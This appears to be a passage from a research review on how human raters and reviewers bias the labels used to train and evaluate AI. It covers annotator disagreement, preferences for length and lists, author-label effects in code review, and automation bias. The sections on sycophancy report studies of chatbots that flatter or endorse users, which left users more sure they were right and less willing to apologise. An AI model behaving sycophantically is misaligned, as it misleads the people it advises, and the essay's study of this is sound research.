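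Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, adapted the idea to about 10,000 people who had rated 50,000 social media comments. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, such as how disrespectful or violent it was. The model behind the analysis is

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = h − d − s − c_k

where p_k is the probability that a rater gives rating k and p_(k−1) is the probability that they give the rating just below it. The comment's hatefulness is h, and d is how much hatefulness the question demands (more for "genocide" than for "disrespect"). The rater's own threshold for seeing hate is s, and c_k is the extra step needed to reach rating k. Because the model estimates hatefulness separately, researchers can ask whether two groups rate equally hateful comments differently. Raters turned out to be more likely to see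 hate in comments about their own racial group.

The same analysis could apply to "helpful". Raters would score each response on whether it is informative, comforting, easy to act on and helpful. A rater who is simply strict will give low scores on all four. If two groups match on the first three and differ only on "helpful", they differ in how they interpret that word.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) found such a pattern among nine language models that answered the hate speech questions. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their answers to the other questions predicted, and applied "violence" and "genocide" less readily. The researchers' reading of individual cases suggested that the models took the severe terms more literally than people do. Agreement statistics would have missed some of this. For example, the models had an alpha of 0.76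 on the violence question, although they did not use its five answer options as an orderly scale.

Differential item functioning cannot by itself show whether a rater understood an instruction differently or disagreed with it. One rater may think "helpful" means comforting. Another may know that the developer meant useful for recovering the money, but still reward comfort because they think it matters more. Both would produce the same statistics, so somebody has to ask the raters why they chose as they did.

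Jafari and colleagues interviewed their psychiatrists. Psychiatrist C had given a high score for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The researchers call this an irreducible conflict of values, but some of the disagreement may come from a vague rubric. A developer could instead ask separately whether the response said that it came from an AI and whether it should have. A and C could hardly disagree about the first question, so any remaining disagreement would be about values.

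The researchers also argue that C had a coherent outlook, because C gave the lowest scores for boundaries and the highest for potential harm. But they describe 5 as the best score on every scale. If that includes the harm scales, C found the responses less harmful than the other raters did, and the argument fails.

Interviews can also mislead, because people can fluently justify choices they never made, as the choice-blindness experiment showed. One precaution is to interview people before any rating begins. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) used seven such interviews to identify what people consider when they judge hate speech, including the speaker's intention and who the target is, and then to develop separate questions about some of these factors.

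### Keep minority verdicts or average them away?

Averaging raters' answers is easiest to justify when the question has a factual answer. If a rater gets the legal deadline for returning a deposit wrong, the majority can outvote them without losing a useful perspective. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, argue for removing noisy labels even when the task is subjective. They trained classifiers to recognise moral concerns, such as fairness or loyalty, in tweets, news articles and Reddit comments. Removing labels that didn't fit those on similar texts improved the classifiers on all three datasets, while removing the same share at random did not.

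This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers scored the classifiers against majority labels and filtered the test data along with the training data. A classifier trained on fewer dissenting labels should be better at predicting the majority label, especially if the dissenters' labels have also been removed from the test data.

Those who want to keep minority verdicts point out that an average may match no rater's judgement, as when psychiatrist A gives a response 4 for boundaries, psychiatrist C gives it 2, and the average is 3. Low overall agreement can also hide groups whose members agree with each other. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a set of labelled tweets with a kappa of only 0.25 across all raters. A preliminary analysis of the set found many demographic groups with high internal agreement whose verdicts differed from the majority's.

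But a stable minority can be wrong or prejudiced. The raters with racist beliefs in Sap and colleagues' study also had a consistent outlook. Sachdeva and colleagues welcome raters who are more alert to hatred of marginalised groups, but they reject sensitivities that reinforce white supremacy. They drew that distinction on moral grounds, and could not have drawn it from a variance estimate. Chew and colleagues add that raters may agree with each other because they share a bad shortcut, or because they are the only experts on the panel.

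Resnick and colleagues say that how to score a model depends on the purpose. If there is a true answer and every mistake does equal harm, as with a missed tumour, they recommend testing the model against the truth, such as biopsy results. If the question is subjective, or if obvious mistakes are worse than borderline ones, they recommend scoring the model against one rater at a time and averaging the scores. Suppose 60% of raters call one comment abusive, 90% call another abusive, and a model labels both as not abusive. The model scores zero on both against the majority verdict, but against individual raters it averages 40% on the first and 10% on the second, so the second mistake counts as worse.

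A moderator still has to leave the comment up or take it down, so the decision will go against somebody's view. Developers should keep the individual verdicts anyway, because they can average them or reweight the raters later but cannot recover the verdicts from an average. The record should also distinguish a "no" from a blank. In one dataset examined in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), an annotator had named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, and much of that person's apparent disagreement with the others came from missing data.

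### What paired tests catch and what they miss

If every rater on a panel favours long answers, studying their disagreements won't reveal the bias, but a paired test with padded answers can.

But a paired test covers only the features that the auditor thought to change. Each psychiatrist might score a response the same whether the patient is named Emily or Lakisha, and A and C would still be 1.7 points apart on boundaries. An auditor can study disagreement without choosing features in advance, using verdicts that the developer has already collected and a record of who gave them. This can reveal a confusing question, an unusually strict rater or a split that nobody expected.

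An auditor could then check the explanation with a paired test, making a second version of each of the 360 responses the psychiatrists rated and adding one sentence to remind the user that the chatbot is an AI and not a professional. If C described their rule correctly, C's scores for boundaries should jump while A's hardly move. Neither result would count as bias, because the reminder is relevant to the question, and the change in each psychiatrist's scores would measure how much they care about it.

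## Do raters reward style over substance?

Raters often prefer longer responses. In MultiPref, a public dataset of preference labels, one response was at least 1.5 times as long as the other in 58.7% of comparisons, and *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that raters chose the longer one in 73% of those. The pattern varies between datasets. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, though most of those pairs were similar in length.

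Neither figure shows whether raters are biased. Suppose that longer answers to tenants usually contain more of the relevant law. A rater who counts legal facts and a rater who only glances at the length will then choose the same responses, and nobody could use their labels to tell which rater is which. Comparing only responses of equal quality would not solve this, because the people judging quality may share the bias, as can happen with gold answers. More generally, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that features such as length are partly informative about quality, so preference data alone may not separate a superficial feature from a relevant one.

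### Rewriting the answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues addressed this problem by having a language model rewrite responses so that, ideally, only one feature changed. For four of their five features, they recruited online raters in the United States and Britain with near-perfect approval records. Each rater picked the better response or called a tie, and had to explain the choice in writing. For the fifth feature, vagueness, three of the researchers judged the responses themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge. A majority of three verdicts decided each pair.

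| Feature added | Pairs with a winner (of 100) | Version with the feature won | All three raters agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 95 | about 90% | 42% |
| Flattery | 85 | about 50% | 22% |
| Length | 89 | 34% | 16% |
| Jargon | 91 | 21% | 32% |
| Vagueness | 98 | under 50% | 57% |

The raters liked lists, disliked jargon and usually preferred the shorter answer. They chose the longer answer in 34% of 89 pairs (plausible range 24% to 44%), so they did not generally prefer longer answers. But they may have disliked something else about the long versions. In the published example, the long version changed "strengthens muscles" to "muscular fortification", which is worse writing regardless of length.

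The last column, derived from the agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report, is a reason for caution. All three raters agreed 16% of the time on length and 22% on flattery. Three people tossing coins would all agree 25% of the time, although the comparison is imperfect because raters could also call a tie. The 50% for flattery could mean that people don't care about it, or that some like it and others strongly dislike it. Each rater judged at most three pairs per feature, which is too few to tell.

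Preference labels in ordinary training data differ from the results on rewritten pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train reward models, treating its labels as human choices. When only one response was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, compared with 21% in the rewritten pairs. Jargon probably has a slight advantage in the raw data because people who know the subject use it, and when both responses show equal knowledge, it only makes the answer harder to read. The preference for lists is weaker in the raw data than in the rewritten pairs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature stands out more when little else differs.

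The raters and questions also differed between the two sources, so the gaps don't measure confounding exactly. The recruited raters knew that the researchers would reject submissions without a careful explanation, so they may have relied less on appearances than someone labelling hundreds of responses a day would.

### Reversing the length of legal documents

Specialists are not necessarily less influenced by length. For *JudgmentBench*, 51 practising lawyers assessed documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 legal tasks. The researchers told the model to write at three levels: "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". In 99.3% of comparisons, the document meant to be better was also longer. The lawyers chose it 66.9% of the time, which could reflect either its quality or its length.

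To find out, the researchers asked lawyers to return and judge pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, with a target length of

2 × (words in the excellent document) − (words in the weaker document)

If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new intermediate document would have about 3,000. It would then be about 1,000 words longer than the excellent document instead of 1,000 words shorter. Twelve lawyers made 300 of these judgements.

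| Comparison | Judgements | Excellent won, original lengths | Excellent won, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The researchers then split the original advantage into a part that goes with length (L) and a part that doesn't (Q). They assumed that being longer had helped the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it:

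70.3% = 50% + Q + L

43.7% = 50% + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. Length is associated with about 66% of the excellent documents' original advantage over chance, and if both documents had been equally long, the excellent one would have won 57% of the time. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 12 lawyers. The 95% confidence interval for length's share is about 44% to 94%, and it doesn't account for similarities between judgements on the same task.

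The researchers warn against calling all of this length bias. A longer legal document may cover more exceptions and analyse them more carefully, and a model told to write three times as much has to add material. The new documents could have been better than the old ones, or padding could have made them worse. The experiment does show that the lawyers' preference for "excellent" work was much weaker than it first appeared.

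The lawyers worked quickly enough that they may have relied on a shortcut, such as document length. Their median comparison took 1.92 minutes, enough to read about 480 words at an ordinary pace. In half of the original pairs, the difference in length alone was roughly 600 words or more. Each lawyer compared the same three documents in pairs, so they had already read some of the text, but they still had little time for legal analysis. If they used length as a cue, they probably noticed only which document was longer, because in the original data a bigger difference did not make them detectably more likely to choose the longer one.

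These results are compatible with the online raters' dislike of padding. Those raters compared answers to single-sentence questions, where they could see that the extra words added nothing, but a lawyer comparing two long memos would have to read both to notice padding.

### Agreeing with the user

AI researchers call excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy. The first large study of its roots in human labels was Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers, and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted

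P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the feature's weight, and σ is the logistic function. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of raters' preferences, but no single feature moved the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. The model can adjust only for the features it includes, so these results are still correlations.

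Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. They used a language model to grade whether users' claims were valid and how much each response agreed with them. The model's grades matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of test items. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

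| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement therefore occurs where agreement is appropriate. The exception is Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own questions. Users who made invalid moral claims there clearly favoured responses that agreed with them. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only played the part of users, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to capture a range of values. The subgroups may be small (the cutoff was 100 examples), but the contrast suggests that flattery is most effective on the person it addresses. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters, who split evenly on flattery, were judging responses that flattered other people.

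Experiments on personal disputes support this. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot set either to endorse their actions or not to. Those who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated its responses 9% higher in quality. They also came away more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. A second experiment, with 804 people and invented users, found the same 9% difference in disputes where an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong. Participants therefore gave higher marks to the advice that most people would have thought worse.

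Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 200 people to discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and the ordinary version had no special instructions. On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower for respect and 0.64 lower for satisfaction than the ordinary version. They rated the sycophantic versions about the same as the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a good deal.

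The accuracy-first version was much better at sticking to correct answers under pressure, but Naveed and Fain measured that on separate factual questions. The discussion topics had no correct answer, so nobody in the study knowingly chose a false response over a true one. The instructions changed the model's manner as well as its opinions, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants minded the disagreement or the way the model expressed it.

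### Confidence and position

None of these experiments varied how confident an answer sounded while keeping its claims the same. Such a test would need care because a hedge can be useful information. Suppose one version of the deposit answer states the deadline flatly and the other adds "I think, but you should check". A rater who can look up the deadline has good reason to prefer the flat version if the deadline is right and the hedged version if it is wrong. Raters who prefer the flat version equally often whether the deadline is right or wrong are responding to the tone.

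Position on the screen is easier to test, and its effect on people looks small. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation study, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the two responses swapped. Human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average, so position could have decided at most about one comparison in ten. Raters may have been more consistent because they remembered their earlier verdicts, and *FiRE* (2026), a machine translation study, decided against testing human raters this way for that reason.

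Measuring position bias doesn't require showing a rater the same pair twice, though. If the software places the responses at random and raters have no position bias, each side should win half of the time, and with 10,000 comparisons the standard error is half a percentage point. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found a 5.1% difference in favour of the second response but could not attribute it to position, because stronger models might have written more of the second responses, a possibility that random placement would have ruled out.

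### Is a liking for style a mistake?

A developer could reasonably object that people who like lists should get them. A tenant looking for a deadline will find it faster in a list than in a paragraph, and being easy to read is part of being useful. On this view, the 90% preference for structure means raters are doing their job.

People seem to want some support from an AI and to distrust too much of it, at least when they are reading about an invented conflict. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed about 1,000 people AI responses to conflicts at work or in private life, written at five levels from critical to gushing. Trust in the AI and its perceived competence rose from the critical response to the neutral or mildly supportive one, then fell as the flattery grew.

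The objection is weaker when raters reward agreement. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choices reflected a real preference about whom to talk to, but a developer would be wrong to treat them as a measure of good advice.

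Rewritten pairs can't show how much substance raters would give up for style, because they test only what raters choose when the substance is equal. The legal documents provide better evidence, since the longer document was meant to be the worse one, and raters chose it slightly more often than the better one. An auditor could measure the trade-off for lists by introducing a series of known faults into the list. In the deposit example, the list might first leave out the advice to keep a copy of the letter, then the advice to write at all, and finally the legal deadline. The share of raters who still choose the list at each step shows how much substance they will give up for that format.

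## Does the supposed author change the verdict on the same work?

Swapping only the name or label on a text avoids the unintended changes that rewriting can introduce. Most experiments of this kind test whether people mark down work they believe came from an AI. Fewer vary the author's rank, gender or race.

### The same passage under three labels

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used English translations of 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, a book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 retell the story in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people each compared five pairs and chose the passage that better matched the intended style, such as Cockney or a sonnet. One group saw no labels, another saw true labels, and a third saw reversed labels, so that GPT-4's passage appeared as "Human-written,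 by Queneau (transl. Wright)".

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) had already tried the same three conditions on crowdworkers in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, with plainer labels ("Human Generated" and "AI Generated") and more practical tasks. The workers judged which of two paragraphs was more readable, which summary of a news article was clearer and more relevant, and which persuasive text made its case better. The table shows how often they chose the AI text. The label effect is the rate with reversed labels minus the rate with true labels.

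| Task | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Readability (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points |
| News summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 points |
| Persuasion (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 points |

Readers without labels slightly preferred GPT-4's passages, and true labels reduced that lead to a nearly even split. If Haverals and Martin had tested only true labels, they might have concluded that the passages were equally good and the readers unbiased. GPT-4's share rose when the labels were reversed, which means that people were following the label. If labels had instead made people read more closely and notice weaknesses in GPT-4's writing, its share should have fallen with reversed labels too.

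The group without labels also makes it possible to check an assumption. Suppose the human label is worth L points to whichever passage carries it, and GPT-4's passages have a lead of Q points on merit. Then

47.8% = 50% + Q − L

61.5% = 50% + Q + L

Solving these gives Q = 4.7 and L = 6.9 points. People who saw no labels should therefore have chosen GPT-4's passage 54.7% of the time, and they chose it 55.3% of the time. The researchers who reversed the lengths of legal documents had to assume this kind of symmetry because they had no pairs of equal length to test it.

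Some of the 13.7 points may reflect respect for Queneau rather than distrust of AI. Queneau invented the exercises, so a reader could reasonably treat his version as the standard for the style. Haverals and Martin tested neutral labels only on language models, which had shown an even larger bias than people.

Zhu and colleagues' labels named nobody famous, but their effect was more than twice as large. The study accepted any worker with an approval rate above 80%, which is a low threshold, and workers who hadn't read both texts properly could go by the label. The figures may therefore exaggerate how much a label sways a careful reader, but they are still worrying for developers who hire raters in the same way.

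The effect looks smaller when people don't see the two labels side by side. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice written by humans and by a language model. Half saw all of it labeled as human, and half saw all of it labeled as AI. The human label raised the average score from 3.60 to 3.91. The real source mattered about twice as much, with the model's advice averaging 4.05 and the human advice 3.46.

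Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable effect when 254 people each read one very short story with a human label, an AI label or no label. But with about 85 readers per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it was at least 0.43 standard deviations, so it could have missed a gap as small as the 0.26 found in the advice experiment.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that this bias could distort RLHF. But in ordinary preference labelling, both responses come from a model and the rater knows it, so distrust of AI favours neither. The risk is greater if raters can tell human answers from model answers when developers mix the two or compare a model with human experts. It is greater still for reviewers, who usually know whether the work they are judging came from a machine.

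### An AI penalty at a Chinese technology company

Code review is a good place to test this, because review tools often display the author's name, job title and use of AI next to the code. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers assessed the same Python code. The researchers told each engineer that either a man or a woman had written it, with or without AI help. Engineers who thought the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, at 6.18 instead of 6.80 on an 11-point scale.

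Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, gives a breakdown:

| Who judged whom | Change in competence rating when the author used AI |
|---|---|
| All reviewers, male author | −0.41 |
| All reviewers, female author | −0.83 |
| Reviewers who had adopted AI, all authors | No significant change |
| Reviewers who had not adopted AI, all authors | −0.90 |
| Men who had not adopted AI, female author | −1.79 |

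The published figures don't fit Gai's statement, in an interview for HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, that male authors were not penalised for using AI. Given the size of the sample and the spread of the ratings, chance alone would produce a drop as large as the men's only about one time in 50. The evidence that women lose more than men is weaker than it sounds, because a rough calculation from the same figures puts the p-value for the difference between the two drops at about 0.09. The more striking figure of 1.79 comes from a small part of the sample, and small subgroups tend to produce extreme results.

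Reviewers gave the engineer a lower rating for competence when the code carried the AI label, and they weren't necessarily wrong to do so. If an assistant wrote some of the code, the code is weaker evidence of what the engineer can do alone. Bias about the work should be measured by the rating of the work, and the label made no significant difference to that rating (the averages were 7.02 and 6.90, p = 0.27).

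The difference in how reviewers treated women and men is harder to defend. Overall, they rated female authors 0.56 points less competent than male authors for identical code. When the author had used AI, they also credited women with 35% of the work and men with 40%, though they could not have told from the code how much the author had done.

### A seniority penalty at Microsoft

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, tested whether the AI penalty would appear among people who use AI all the time. In October and November 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, making 1,788 reviews. Three pieces contained planted bugs, and the fourth, a noughts-and-crosses program, had none.

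A header above each piece of code gave the author's name and title, either Level 1 Engineer (junior) or Principal Engineer (senior). The commit message, a short note describing a code change, ended with a sentence saying whether AI had assisted. Every engineer saw all four combinations of title and AI use, and the researchers randomly assigned a combination to each piece of code.

The engineers rated the code for quality, readability and security, and rated the author on competence and laziness. Butler and colleagues put the ratings on a common scale and combined them, so that a difference of 1 is roughly one standard deviation. They then fitted

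rating = senior + AI + (senior × AI) + piece of code + whether a comment was compulsory + reviewer

The "reviewer" term accounts for each engineer's general strictness, and "senior × AI" allows the AI label's effect to differ between junior and senior authors. The comment term is there because the researchers started requiring at least one written comment partway through, after some engineers had left none even on buggy code.

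The AI label changed the competence rating by −0.034, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.061. In a model of this form, that is the effect for junior authors, but the effect for senior authors was not measurably different. The label had no detectable effect on any other rating. Butler and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company's penalty would be about −0.28 on this scale, far outside the interval.

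The job title affected the ratings. Reviewers rated senior authors 0.178 higher for competence (p < 0.001) and their code 0.148 higher (p = 0.001). The second result is more troubling. A principal engineer probably is more competent than a beginner, so a reviewer has some reason to let the title influence their opinion of the person, but the code was the same and the reviewers could read all of it. A gap of 0.148 is enough to move an average piece of code down to about the 44th percentile. The gap was no larger among senior reviewers than junior ones, so senior engineers favouring their own rank doesn't explain it.

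The title may not account for the whole effect. The junior authors were always called Reese and Skylar and the senior ones Leslie and Pat. All four names suit either sex, but Leslie and Pat may suggest somebody older, and the design can't separate the effect of a name from the effect of a title. Using many names and assigning them to titles at random, as the hiring studies did, would have solved this.

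The supposed author's seniority had no detectable effect on how many comments reviewers left or on whether they would recommend the author for a job. The result for comments casts doubt on Butler and colleagues' suggestion that bias might explain about a third of the difference in pushback between junior and senior engineers at Google. Pushback is something reviewers do, and the number of comments was the experiment's closest measure of it. The suggestion rests on an earlier analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google, which found that senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of facing strong pushback from reviewers than junior engineers. Butler and colleagues converted this into a gap of 0.534 standard deviations and divided their own effect of 0.178 by it. They call this an order-of-magnitude estimate.

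### Why the two companies differ

Familiarity with AI is the explanation that Butler and colleagues favour. Of the Microsoft engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code at least occasionally, while only 41% of engineers at the Chinese company had tried its assistant after a year. The numbers fit well. At the Chinese company, the penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not adopted AI and 0.02 among those who had. If the same were true at Microsoft, the average penalty would be

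0.022 × 0.46 + 0.978 × 0.02 ≈ 0.03

which is almost exactly what Butler and colleagues measured. Their interval is wide enough to fit other explanations too, and nobody assigned engineers at random to become familiar with AI. Those who adopt it early may have thought well of it beforehand. Microsoft also sells AI coding tools, so its staff may be unusually well disposed to them.

Other evidence on familiarity is mixed. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted others less for admitting that they had used AI. Butler and colleagues report that the loss of trust was smaller among people who like technology, but it didn't disappear. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that raters who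 were confident in their own writing were the most likely to mark down AI-assisted writing. Pride in a skill may therefore matter as well as experience with the tool.

Another possible explanation is that many of the Microsoft engineers never noticed the AI sentence. Butler and colleagues didn't ask them whether they had, but searched their optional written feedback for mentions of AI. Reviewers mentioned it in 28 of 238 comments on code with the AI label and 7 of 236 comments on the rest. Some reviewers had clearly noticed the sentence, but the comments don't show whether most of them did.

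If a label affects only the people who notice it, a true penalty of 0.28 shrinks to 0.28 times the share who noticed. The reduced penalty would fall inside Butler and colleagues' interval only if that share were below 0.130 / 0.28, or about 46%, so more than about 54% would have had to miss the label.

Reviewers may miss a disclosure that AI wrote the work. In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) placed an AI disclosure next to a news article, and 78.8% of readers later remembered correctly whether there had been one. If those who hadn't noticed guessed at random, only about 58% had taken it in. A one-sentence disclosure at the end of a commit message may be easier to overlook. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that readers trusted a news story about as much with a one-line disclosure as with none, but trusted it less with a detailed one.

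The check on the seniority label also went badly, with engineers naming the right level only 48.1% of the time. Butler and colleagues think many took the question as a request to judge the author's ability from the code, as one engineer in a pilot had done. The question also referred people to the commit message, although the title was in the header. If many engineers did miss the title, its effect on those who saw it must have been larger than the average effect.

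Whether people think of the AI as an author or a tool matters less here, because both companies' reviewers read about a human author who had used AI. That distinction may explain why other studies found stronger reactions. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) tested 37 students, who rejected patches more often when the label said that a machine had produced them. The machine in that study worked alone, with no human to take responsibility. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports a similar difference among language models that review scientific papers. They didn't mark authors down for using AI assistance, but they all marked down a paper whose stated author was an AI. Nobody seems to have run that comparison on human code reviewers.

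The designs also differed in a way that could hide a bias. Each Microsoft engineer saw two authors who had used AI and two who hadn't, and could have guessed the study's purpose. Cheong and colleagues abandoned a similar design after participants in a pilot quickly realised that the study was about bias. They gave each person a single article instead, and only 1.1% guessed the purpose. If the Microsoft engineers were trying to avoid bias, though, they did so only about AI, since they still marked down the junior authors.

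Familiarity is probably the main explanation, because it accounts for the pattern within the Chinese company as well as the difference between the two. A stronger test would put the AI label in the header beside the job title, give each reviewer one piece of code, and ask afterwards what they remembered about the author.

### Race, gender and dialect

Records of real reviews can't show whether the author's identity affects the verdict, because different people submit different work. *Code Reviews in Open Source Projects* (2022) compared men and women in 14 sets of reviews. Women waited significantly longer for a review in three sets, and men waited significantly longer in seven. Either group might have submitted harder changes or worked on busier projects.

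Cheong and colleagues showed 1,970 people the same news article with a photograph and biography of its supposed author, who was Asian, Black or white, and a man, a woman or non-binary. Readers who were told that AI tools had helped with the article rated it lower by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and this difference did not vary significantly with the author's race or gender. About 109 people saw each of the 18 combinations of race, gender and AI disclosure, so the experiment could have missed modest differences. It also used only one article, about inclusive healthcare, and readers may respond differently to an author's race or gender on other subjects.

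In the best-known content moderation experiment on this question, described in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers whether tweets could offend anyone. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's apparent dialect, and a third was prompted to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the share of "yes" answers fell from 42.5% with the text alone to 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the race prompt.

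The extra information probably corrected some misreadings, since words that sound aggressive to an outsider can be friendly within the dialect. But the workers, three-quarters of whom were white, may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiment compared giving information about the author with giving none. Because it didn't attribute the same tweet to a Black author and then to a white one, it doesn't measure how much race itself sways a moderator. Seven years later, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of bias in moderation, relies on the experiment as evidence that annotators contribute to that bias.

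In moderation, an auditor can't assume that the author's identity should be irrelevant. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024), six transgender and non-binary annotators judged posts that contained slurs against LGBTQ people. They called 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and 82.4% if the author did not. Part of this gap follows from their instructions, which counted most kinds of harm only when an outsider was responsible. But the rule is sensible, because a slur that someone uses about themself means something different from the same slur used by a stranger, and a moderator who always ignored the author would make mistakes.

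Status may sway moderators as well. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, recruited 50 people to judge real disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review site, and found several biases towards the merchant, usually the more powerful side. But the signs of power were part of the disputes, such as a merchant citing the platform's rules or offering compensation, and these can also be good reasons to side with the merchant. Swapping only the words "customer" and "merchant" wouldn't isolate the effect of status either, since the two have different obligations. A cleaner test would keep the merchant's argument the same and change the merchant from a corner shop to a national chain.

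No published experiment seems to have tested whether the raters who produce preference labels for RLHF choose a different response when the race, gender or dialect of the chatbot's user changes. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tests reward models for bias against African American English, but notes that outsiders know little about who labels most of the data behind such models. A biased reward model could have learned its bias from its raters or from the text it was first trained on.

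The missing experiment would be easy to run. Raters would choose between responses A and B to the tenant's question, once with the question in standard English and once in African American English, with the facts and both responses unchanged. If they chose the sympathetic response without the legal deadline more often when the question was in one dialect than in the other, the dialect would be affecting what they thought the tenant needed. Dialect is a better first test than names because raters always see how a user writes but often don't see the user's name. With raters as inconsistent as those in the memory study, about 1,000 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

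## Do human reviewers correct a biased AI or follow it?

A reviewer often sees an AI's recommendation along with the work and its author's name. In hiring, for example, the software may already have marked some applicants as recommended. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow bad advice and to miss problems that the machine didn't flag. People can also be too reluctant to follow a program that is usually right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A reviewer whom the law expects to correct an AI's biases may instead pass them on or add new ones.

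### Changing only the advice

Agreement with an AI is weak evidence of deference. A recruiter who agrees with nine recommendations in ten may be copying them, or may have judged the applicants independently and reached the same view. To find out, researchers keep the applications the same and change the recommendation at random. Suppose recruiters have to choose between Emily and Lakisha, whose CVs are equally good. Some recruiters see a recommendation for Emily, some see one for Lakisha, and some see none. The share choosing Emily could follow any of these patterns:

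| Pattern | No advice | AI recommends Emily | AI recommends Lakisha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters have their own bias and ignore the AI | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Recruiters have no bias and follow the AI | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Recruiters have no bias alone, but follow the AI mainly when it recommends Emily | 50% | 80% | 45% |

In the last row, Emily would still win 62.5% of the contests if the AI recommended each woman half of the time. Neither the AI nor the recruiters would have produced that bias alone. Detecting this requires the group without advice, because recruiters who chose Emily 62.5% of the time without advice, and who moved 17.5 points towards whichever woman the AI recommended, would also produce the 80% and 45%.

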